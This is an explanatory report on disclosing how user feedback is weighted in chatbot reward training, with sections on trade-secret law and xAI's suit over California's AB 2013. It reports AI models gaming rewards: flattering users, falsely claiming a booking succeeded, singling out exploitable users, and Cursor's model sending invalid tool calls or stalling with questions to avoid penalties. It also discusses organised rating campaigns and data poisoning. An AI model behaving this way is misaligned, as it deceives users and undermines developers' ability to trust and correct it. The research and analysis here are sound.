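# Risks of disclosing how user feedback is used to train chatbots: trade secrets and feedback manipulation

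## What a chatbot's reward is made of, and why developers keep it private

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on enormous collections of text to predict what comes next. Users react to these chatbots by giving a thumbs-up, complaining or abandoning a conversation halfway, and developers use some of these reactions in further training. Developers mostly do not say how much the reactions count. Opponents of disclosure argue that competitors would copy the training method, organised groups of users would skew the ratings, and attackers would corrupt the data.

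### How post-training works

After its first round of training, a model only continues text. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of a base version of Meta's Llama model that received the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Post-training is further training that turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers and stops.

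OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training process. The company first trains the model to imitate a broad set of good responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

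People cannot score millions of responses by hand, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared pairs of responses and picked the more engaging one. The reward model gives each response a number r, and the gap between two numbers stands for the chance that a person prefers A to B:

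P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the annotators' choices. A thumbs-up on a single response gives no pair to compare, so Nie and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability of such reactions directly.

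User feedback here means feedback from ordinary users, not paid annotators. Users give some of it deliberately. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 32 AI products that ask for it, from dedicated chatbots to shopping assistants. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's version in May 2023, which had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each response, a comment box, and a question about whether a regenerated answer was better or worse than the original. It also notes that OpenAI used feedback on false answers, together with other labelled data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts than its predecessor. Developers infer other feedback from users' behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of Meta's assistant,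 mentions whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day.

### The reward as a weighted sum

A chatbot has to do several things at once, so developers combine several scores. A simple version looks like this:

R = w1 × helpfulness + w2 × safety + w3 × user feedback

R is the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. Helpfulness is a score for how well a response does what the user asked, from a reward model trained on annotators' judgments. Safety is a score from another reward model, which gives harmful responses lower scores. User feedback is the predicted chance that a real user would react well to the response. The three w's are weights that the developer chooses, and they determine the trade-off when a response scores high on one measure and low on another.

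Suppose a user shows the chatbot a business plan with a fatal flaw (the numbers here are invented). A frank response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Both score 0.9 for safety. If the developer weights helpfulness at 0.6, safety at 0.3 and user feedback at 0.1, the frank response wins by 0.84 to 0.72. If the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the flattering response wins by 0.78 to 0.72. With these scores, the flattering response wins whenever the weight on user feedback is more than half the weight on helpfulness, and users can't tell from the finished product whether it is.

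Real systems are more complicated than this formula. Han and colleagues used these three terms and published their weights, but each term had its own reward model and its own set of prompts, so they trained for three goals side by side instead of adding up three scores for every response. A weight also means little without the scale of the score it multiplies, because doubling every user-feedback score has the same effect as doubling w3. Some feedback is used outside the formula. OpenAI, for example, looks at thumbs ratings in small trials with real users before it decides whether to release an update.

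The formula also covers less of post-training than it once did. In a 2026 Interconnects podcast, *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, the researcher Nathan Lambert explains that post-training in 2022 centred on a reward model built from human comparisons. Developers now put much of their effort into tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and into training specialist models that they then merge into one. Lambert guesses that developers still use some human preference data, though reward models are no longer the main target. A published w3 would therefore describe only one part of the training, though probably the part that most affects tone and flattery.

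### Five levels of disclosure

Reward composition is the set of choices about which signals make up the reward, how much each counts, and how the developer filters and combines them. A developer can reveal a little of this or nearly all of it.

| Level | What the developer reveals | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether it uses user feedback | "We train our models partly on ratings from users." |
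| 2 | Which signals it uses | "We use thumbs ratings and repeated questions, but not time spent in the app." |
| 3 | The weights | "Helpfulness counts for 60% of the reward, safety for 30% and user feedback for 10%." |
| 4 | The filtering and aggregation rules | "We ignore accounts under 30 days old and count at most five ratings per account per day." |
| 5 | The data or the reward model itself | "Anyone may download our reward model and the two million ratings behind it." |

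These levels of disclosure differ in the kind of information they reveal, as well as the amount. Disclosing a signal's weight shows readers how much that signal matters, which is mostly what a worried user wants to know. Disclosing a filtering rule shows them how to get a rating counted. Anyone who has the reward model itself can score responses on their own computer, as often as they like, without using the chatbot.

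### Why outsiders want to know

The main worry is that a model trained on approval may learn to win it through harmful or deceptive behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early controlled demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a small, already safety-trained Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged drug use when the user plainly wanted encouragement. In a booking task, it claimed that the booking had gone through when the software had returned an error the user could not see.

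The researchers then set up the therapy simulation so that only 2% of users rewarded responses they should not have. The model identified those users from cues in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Remedies had mixed results. When another model screened the booking conversations before training, the lying stopped, but the chatbot began steering people away from booking at all. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change. If tests of the finished model can miss the problem, disclosures about how the developer trained it become more valuable.

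Those users were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of the set-ups were unrealistic. Later evidence from live products is milder but supports the same conclusion. Nie and colleagues modelled two signals from Meta's real users, the thumbs-up and the decision to keep chatting. They judged both unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning because they invite reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common, and to skip it when the chatbot asked a useful clarifying question. The team used the two signals only to rank candidate training responses. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that, in simulations, deception and disinformation rose sharply when models competed for an audience's approval, while performance improved only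 slightly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that fabrications increased more than fourfold when models were rewarded for changing a listener's beliefs, which is a stronger incentive to manipulate than a thumbs-up.

Other recent work gives mixed evidence on whether users' ratings cause sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before any training on preferences began. The preference stage raised it in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But their models learned from fixed preference datasets, not from the live ratings of a chatbot's own users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*,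 examined three such datasets and found that people's overall preference for agreement is weak and depends heavily on the rater and the topic. When a user was in the wrong on a moral or personal matter, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more validating response by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators in a dataset designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less validating one.

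One theoretical explanation for this variation, from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), is that optimisation increases flattery when flattering answers are over-represented among the responses that already score highly. Whether that holds for a particular chatbot depends on its signals, weights and filters (levels 2 to 4 in the table). Outsiders have no good way to tell whether companies make chatbots flatter on purpose, so users guess. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) records many who believe that companies do so to keep people engaged, and others who think the flattery is a side effect of training.

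### Three objections to disclosure

The main commercial objection to disclosure is that good weights are expensive to find. Han and colleagues compared three settings of a single weight. One round of training occupied 256 high-end chips for a day or two, and the live trial that followed put at least a million prompts through each version. A rival who knew the best setting could skip the others, and a full recipe contains many such settings. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2024 that post-training is "something of a moat" because it takes skilled people and a great deal of tacit knowledge. He was speaking about post-training as a whole, not about publishing weights, and his reason partly undercuts the objection, since a list of weights leaves out tacit knowledge. Still, a company can object to a disclosure that would reveal only part of its method, and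 trade secret law gives it a way to argue this in court.

One worry is that a chatbot's large user base could be organised into rating campaigns. A political movement might want friendlier answers about its cause, or admirers of a retired model might want its personality back, and either could ask thousands of people to rate accordingly. Without disclosure, the organisers do not know whether these ratings are used in training, which makes it hard to keep volunteers interested. If a developer announced that a thumbs-down on political answers counts double, organisers would know which answers to target and could use the extra weight to recruit volunteers. Cooper and Zafiroglu found that ChatGPT's interface encourages quick, individual ratings and discourages collective ones, so a published formula might give users the common plan they now lack. Operators of search engines and review sites have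 long defended secret ranking rules on similar grounds.

Poisoning takes fewer people but more skill. An attacker adds or alters preference data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, perhaps only on one subject. Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", and Williams and colleagues list deliberate steering among the reasons ratings go wrong. An attacker who knew the filtering rules could design data to pass them, and one who had the reward model could test the attack in private. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, weighed a similar risk in October 2025, when it published a study of poisoned training documents. It acknowledged that publishing might encourage attackers but decided that the benefits were greater. The study dealt with web text in the first round of training, not with user ratings or the make-up of a reward.

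### The marginal effect of disclosure

These objections rest on real weaknesses, but evidence that people can manipulate feedback does not show that disclosure makes it easier. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model found the susceptible users by trial and error, without being given a description of the reward. At Meta, users' ordinary habits made the thumbs-up a misleading signal, even though those users were not trying to influence anything.

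The quantity to estimate is the marginal effect of disclosure:

marginal effect = risk with publication − risk without publication

If a rating campaign has a 20% chance of shifting a chatbot's answers when the weights are secret and a 22% chance when they are public (again, invented figures), publishing the weights adds two percentage points to the risk. An objector who cites the full 22% is including the 20% risk that exists even when the weights are secret.

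Anthropic defended its own decision with an argument of this type. It reasoned that attackers were limited more by their access to the training data than by not knowing how many poisoned documents an attack requires. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could simply make the page longer. Ratings raise the same question of what attackers lack. If the hard part of an attack is acquiring thousands of accounts that look genuine, learning the value of w3 would help an attacker little, but learning that the developer ignores accounts under 30 days old could help a good deal.

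The answer also depends on what people already know. ChatGPT's users can see the thumbs buttons, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirms that the company trains on them, so level 1 adds almost nothing there. Publishing some details could even reduce the risk. Anthropic expected publication to help defenders more than attackers, because a poisoner has to commit to the bad data before the developer inspects it. Rivals can already hire experienced staff or, as Schulman pointed out, train on a competitor's outputs, so the commercial harm of disclosure is only what the published weights would add to that.

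## What developers have already published about user feedback in training

Several companies have already published the kind of detail that opponents of disclosure want to keep secret. OpenAI explained a failed update to ChatGPT, Meta released the weights from a live experiment, the coding company Cursor described two loopholes in its reward, and Anthropic analysed half a million interactions that its users had rated. If disclosure invites copying or manipulation, some copying or manipulation might have followed these publications.

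### A named signal without a weight

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company responded on Sunday by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

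OpenAI published two explanations within the week. In the first, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the second, on 2 May, it said the update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including some to ChatGPT's memory and to how recent its data was, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

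Adding a new signal can weaken the primary signal's influence even if the primary signal's weight stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal has a weight of 1 and makes up the whole reward. If the developer adds a ratings signal with a weight of 0.25, the primary signal's share falls to 80%. If the ratings signal rewards praise for a bad poem and the primary signal doesn't, training now pushes somewhat harder towards praise.

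This was a level 2 disclosure. OpenAI did not give the weight of the new signal, say what the primary signal measured, or explain how it filtered the ratings. It also did not make clear how its use of feedback had changed. In its first post, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of training, and it had used feedback on false answers when it trained GPT-4. The change in April 2025 seems to have been the addition of a separate term for ratings in the reward.

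Outsiders could not have predicted the failure from the weight alone. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the trouble may have come from the combination. OpenAI's own checks missed the problem, partly because none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. But if outsiders had known that ratings now had their own term in the reward, they would have known what to test for, since Williams and colleagues had demonstrated the risk the year before. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it later conceded that it had said too little in its release notes.

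OpenAI promised fuller notes in future, including known limitations. Its standing policy on user data is much less specific. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company states that it trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, a level 1 disclosure.

### Weights from Meta's test models

In July 2025 Han and colleagues published the weights from an experiment on Meta's assistant, along with the results of changing one of them. Their reward model predicted whether a user would give a response a heart reaction. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, but hearts were a better sign than thumbs-up that a user would stay active. When a user's share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active the following week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with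 5% higher odds.

The team trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts, then tried each on real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on heart reactions | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
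| Change in heart reactions from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart to a friendly farewell, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The more weight hearts had in training, the more often the assistant said goodbye. Both heart-trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking. They had no complete fix, and their partial one was to try several weights and avoid the high ones.

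The gains were small in absolute terms. The 28% increase, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. Given the margin of error, the moderate version's gain could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 19%.

Even with exact weights, it is hard to say how much users' reactions counted. Han and colleagues say the aggressive version gave hearts a 30% weight, but its three weights add up to 1.3, so hearts made up 23% of the total weight. Neither figure measures how much hearts influenced the assistant's behaviour, because the scores were on different scales. The lower rows of the table are more informative because they show how each weight affected the product. Results like these would be worth requesting even from a company that refused to publish its weights.

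Han and colleagues also disclosed how they handled filtering (level 4). Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals. The team tried removing such examples with a small safety classifier, with little benefit. They left adversarial examples in the data, did no major filtering, and relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. This would help an attacker, because it means that hostile reactions reached the reward model. However, the paper describes an experiment, and Meta may filter the data for its main products differently.

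The published weights are also those used in the experiment. Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck a healthy balance, but they did not say which weights, if any, Meta went on to use in its public assistant. They also did not publish the reward model or the conversations. A chart comparing predicted and actual rates of heart reactions for ten earlier models is marked "Numbers redacted", although the text gives the correlation, 0.95. Meta apparently protected its products' performance figures more than these weights, which slightly weakens the argument that weights are the valuable secret.

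Meta's later account of its AI characters listed more signals but gave no weights. Nie and colleagues tried five signals: whether the user replied within ten minutes, hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and written comments. They also published some of their rules for sampling conversations, including one that capped any single character's share of the sample at 3%. Fans of one character who read about the cap would know to spread their conversations over several others, but that takes extra effort, so the cap still limits manipulation somewhat after publication.

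### Feedback outside the reward

If developers train several versions of a chatbot and release the one that users like best in a trial, users' reactions influence the product even if the developers don't train on those reactions.

Some expert testers thought OpenAI's April update felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small number of users responded well to it in a trial. OpenAI says its measures for such trials include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns".

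The New York Times later reported that the winning candidate, labelled HH internally, came out ahead because users returned to it more often, according to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved it anyway. OpenAI's phrase "usage patterns" was accurate but did not reveal how much return visits had mattered.

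Meta has since described a system for making such choices before a live trial. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. They ran each candidate on 4,832 fixed test cases and averaged the classifier's scores. They then used the gap between the candidate's average and that of a control version to forecast engagement over a seven-day trial.

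The team checked the forecasts against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The forecasts never got the direction wrong and scored 81.1% on F1, a measure that combines the share of predicted changes that were real with the share of real changes that were predicted. Without the conversion step, the classifier's raw scores got the direction wrong 31 times and scored 34.3%.

Meta used the forecasts to choose between checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) and to adjust system prompts. Li and colleagues say the classifier is not a training objective. They withheld the internal names of their test sets and anonymised the results of the live experiments.

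A company with such a system could truthfully say that its reward gives no weight to return visits, and still select for them every time it released a model. A useful level 2 statement would therefore have to list the signals that influence releases as well as those used in training.

### Faults published after repair

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes how Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on what programmers do with its output. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it, as often as every five hours. In live tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

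Cursor named these signals but not their weights, so most of its disclosure is at level 2. By describing two faults in the reward, it also revealed rules that it had already changed.

Cursor's model Composer uses tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool request, so an invalid request could never count against the model. Composer began deliberately sending invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts invalid requests as failures.

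The other fault was that part of the reward depended on the code Composer changed, so asking a clarifying question carried no risk of a penalty. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, and it made fewer edits until Cursor noticed the trend and adjusted the reward. Meta had the opposite problem with the thumbs-up, which undervalued clarifying questions. These two user signals pushed the same behaviour in opposite directions, which is one reason to ask companies which signals they use.

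Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each attempt at reward hacking works like a bug report. That is plausible for programmers, who find out fairly quickly whether their code runs, but less so for someone who asks a chatbot whether his new theory of physics is correct.

A month later, OpenAI published a similar diagnosis in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the release of GPT‑5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality at the time, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had created a reward to encourage this personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward favoured responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins over responses to the same problems that didn't.

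The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, probably partly because OpenAI reuses model-written text as training data. The company removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its data, but GPT‑5.5 had already started training and also had the habit. Although the reward did not come from user ratings, the episode gives some idea of what OpenAI would publish about a reward a year after the sycophancy failure. It disclosed the reward's purpose, its defect and the evidence for the diagnosis, but again not its weight.

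Nie and colleagues reported a failure of their own in more numerical detail. They track how often a reward model scores a new version's responses higher than the previous version's. This figure was typically between 50% and 65% for successful releases. Their twelfth version reached 70.7% on conversations from the public product but only 43.7% on internal ones, a sign that it had fitted the quirks of one reward model. When real users tried it, usage among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now aims for about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

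These companies described their faults after changing the training, so readers learned little they could exploit. This is a form of delayed disclosure, which has its own drawbacks.

### High ratings for harmful conversations

Cursor's argument about bug reports depends on users noticing when something has gone wrong. Anthropic has published the best evidence on whether chatbot users notice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the chatbot might lead users to false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or script personal decisions they would otherwise make themselves. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which the chatbot might distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

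The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where the text contained signs of actual harm, ratings were still above average if users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average if they had relied on the chatbot's moral verdicts or scripts. Many users in the second group had expressed regret. Users seem to have given lower ratings only when they noticed the harm.

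Sharma and colleagues warn that this could create "problematic incentives" if developers use such feedback to train preference models (another name for reward models). They do not say whether Anthropic does so, or how much the ratings would count. The analysis barely reaches level 1 as a disclosure of Anthropic's own training, but it is more informative about what a thumbs-up measures than many level 2 disclosures are.

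The team also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude produce 32 responses to each, and used the reward model to pick the best response from increasingly large groups. Picking from larger groups did not change the rate of disempowering responses much. The reward model therefore lacked the strong preference for such responses that raw ratings would suggest, but it also did little to prevent them. Outsiders do not know what went into the reward model, so they cannot tell whether Anthropic had left thumbs ratings out, filtered them, or outweighed them with something else.

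The ratings are imperfect evidence. Each applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of something other than the worrying part, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who do not. The researchers published their classification prompts, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own ratings without revealing their model weights.

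### Copying and manipulation after publication

Cursor described how it trained its autocomplete feature before its work on Composer. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the feature learned from the suggestions users accepted and rejected, with more than 400 million requests a day to draw on.

The open-source project RLinf has built a system similar to Cursor's. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an RLinf guide whose subtitle names Cursor's method, adapts a coding plugin called Continue so that pressing Tab counts as acceptance. Making other edits or waiting ten seconds counts as rejection. Imitating Cursor's general approach does not require knowing its weights. However, RLinf does not have Cursor's 400 million daily requests, and no disclosure about the reward would give it that many.

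At least one competitor, Meta, also used OpenAI's explanation. Nie and colleagues cited it among their reasons for not using Meta's thumbs-up signal directly in reinforcement learning. Meta's users were probably better off because the company had this warning, though OpenAI could reasonably complain that a rival had benefited from its mistake.

Knowledge can also spread without publication when researchers change employers. The same paper's author list shows that two of Meta's researchers had moved to OpenAI and one to xAI by the time the paper appeared. All three had worked on a system whose reward weights the paper omits, though they may have had duties of confidentiality.

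No known report links a rating campaign or a poisoning attack to any of these disclosures. This is weak evidence that the disclosures were harmless, because successful manipulation could easily look like ordinary approval. In Meta's heart experiment, each version answered at least a million prompts. At one heart per 1,000 messages, the baseline would have received roughly 1,000 hearts and the moderate version 1,100. About a hundred organised users could have produced that gap. Random assignment would have spread them across the three versions, but they could still have had an effect by rewarding the same style wherever they saw it.

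A lack of reported manipulation is weak evidence that disclosures like these don't attract it, if most cases never become public. As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that such disclosures attract manipulation and, if they do, a 10% chance that the public hears about it in any one case. If four companies publish and nobody hears of any manipulation, the 50% should fall only to about 40%. With a 90% chance of hearing about each case, the same lack of reports would bring it close to zero. Companies could make their clean records more convincing by publishing how they look for manipulation and how often they find it.

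The companies also knew their own defences and could leave out whatever they thought dangerous, so the absence of reported harm is much weaker evidence about the details they withheld than about those they judged safe to publish. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods for collecting it, so there is little experience of full disclosure at level 5. The gap at level 4 matters more for manipulation. No company explained in these publications how it decides which accounts' ratings to trust, which is probably the detail an organised group would most like to have.

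## Trade secret claims in court and the value of the secret to a rival

A developer can claim its reward weights or rating filters as trade secrets to keep them private. US law treats trade secrets as a kind of property, so a state that forces a company to publish one may have to pay for it. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, made this argument in a federal lawsuit against California in December 2025. The law it challenged covers training data, not reward weights, but a company would probably make a similar argument to avoid publishing its reward weights.

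### What counts as a trade secret

California law and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act apply nearly the same test. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors do not know it, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it from them. The owner does not have to register the secret, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. Trade secret law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but it allows competitors to work out the same information independently or by studying the finished product.

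A set of reward weights could pass this test, even though it is public knowledge that chatbots have thumbs buttons and that developers train for helpfulness and safety. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI cites a 2006 federal decision that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. The company also lists its precautions: employees sign confidentiality provisions, can open only the datasets they need, and lose access when the project no longer requires it. A developer that took similar care with its weights would probably satisfy the second half of the test. One that published its weights, as Meta did for its heart experiment, would lose any trade secret claim to them.

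*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains that companies can more easily claim "nuts and bolts" information, such as a food recipe, as trade secrets than general descriptions, which reveal less. By this reasoning, a company could hardly claim the fact that it trains on ratings (level 1). It might sometimes be able to claim its list of signals (level 2), and it would have a much better case for its exact weights and filtering rules (levels 3 and 4).

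### Forced publication as a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. It objected when Congress let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' applications.

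The Court's answer depended on what Monsanto could have expected when it submitted each batch of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so disclosing secrets submitted in that period could be a taking. After the law changed in 1978, Monsanto knew the agency might disclose its data but submitted it anyway to sell its products, so it could not claim a taking for that data.

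California's law applies retroactively to models released since January 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that this could strengthen xAI's claim. A law about reward weights that applied only to future models would be easier to defend. Developers revise their rewards often, so the law would soon apply mainly to weights that companies had developed after they knew the rules.

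xAI makes the takings argument in two forms. In a per se taking, the government takes over the property outright, as when it builds a road across someone's land. xAI argues that the whole point of a trade secret is to exclude others from it, so forced publication destroys the property entirely. Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won a per se claim over a trade secret.

xAI's more conventional argument is that the law is a regulatory taking, meaning that it interferes with the property so much that the state should pay. Courts weigh three factors: the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action, including its public purpose. xAI points out that it began developing models in early 2023, months before a legislator introduced the bill. Hattingh replies that AI regulation was then so new that no company could reasonably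 have assumed that none would follow. He also sees a public interest in the information. Knowing a model's data sources, for example, can help outsiders judge how exposed it is to data poisoning. Disclosure could therefore help people find weaknesses as well as exploit them.

One of xAI's precedents may fit reward weights better than datasets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court ruled against a Massachusetts law that required cigarette manufacturers to list the additives in each brand in descending order of quantity and allowed the state to publish the lists. A ranked list of a chatbot's training signals would be a similar disclosure. The court wanted a state that destroys valuable trade secrets to show more than a possible benefit, so a state that required companies to publish weights would need good evidence that the public could use them.

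### What California's law requires

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used (Civil Code section 3111). The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including who owns the data, roughly how much there is, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

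The law also covers data used in fine-tuning, so it extends to post-training. Two of the topics come close to covering user feedback. If a dataset has labels, the developer must describe their types, and a thumbs-up attached to a response is arguably a label. The developer must also state whether it cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose.

A generous answer to these questions would reach level 2, because it would disclose that the company uses thumbs ratings and removes some of them to reduce spam. The 12 topics do not include how much a rating counts (level 3) or which ratings the company removes (level 4). The list is open-ended, which is one of xAI's complaints, but every topic on it concerns data.

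AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, unlike some other AI laws, which let companies redact them. It also sets no penalties of its own. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the state would probably enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. As Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports, the company argued that its datasets and the way it uses them are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

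xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources of its data, the size of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them. It argued that competitors who learned its sources would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. If they learned the sizes, they could look for gaps in their own collections. The cleaning methods would show them which data xAI considered most useful. One of its examples was legal text. Many developers might collect documents from court websites, and one that had also thought of less obvious sources would have an advantage until the others found out.

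This is a plausible account of how companies might copy one another's use of public documents, but it applies less well to user feedback. A competitor that learned OpenAI trains on ChatGPT ratings could not collect those ratings. It could only start using ratings from its own customers, which it may already be doing.

xAI also argued that consumers would gain almost nothing from the disclosures because they care about how a model performs, and that test results would help them more. There is some truth in this, since the results of Meta's heart experiment were more informative than its weights. But tests reveal only what someone has thought to measure, and OpenAI released its sycophantic update after tests that did not cover sycophancy.

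Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 4 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) dates the order to 5 March, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported it on the evening of the 4th.

To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win the case. Its trade secret argument failed at this stage because xAI had not described its secrets specifically enough. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, explains that a company must describe a trade secret in enough detail to separate it from general knowledge in the field. xAI acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, but argued that the differences matter. It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

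The judge accepted that training datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" qualify as trade secrets (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). But he found that xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" had prevented a decision in its favour.

A developer objecting to the publication of its weights would also have to show in detail that they differ from common practice and explain what a competitor could do with them. It could do so without making the weights public, because courts can keep evidence confidential. xAI cites orders that protected AI training data in other cases. A company with exact numbers and a record of the experiments behind them might well meet the standard that xAI did not.

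xAI came closer with its argument that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that this claim would succeed, but not a likelihood. He thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than other speech. California would then have to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. According to PPC Land, he found that it strained credulity to argue that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but he wanted more evidence on whether the law went too far.

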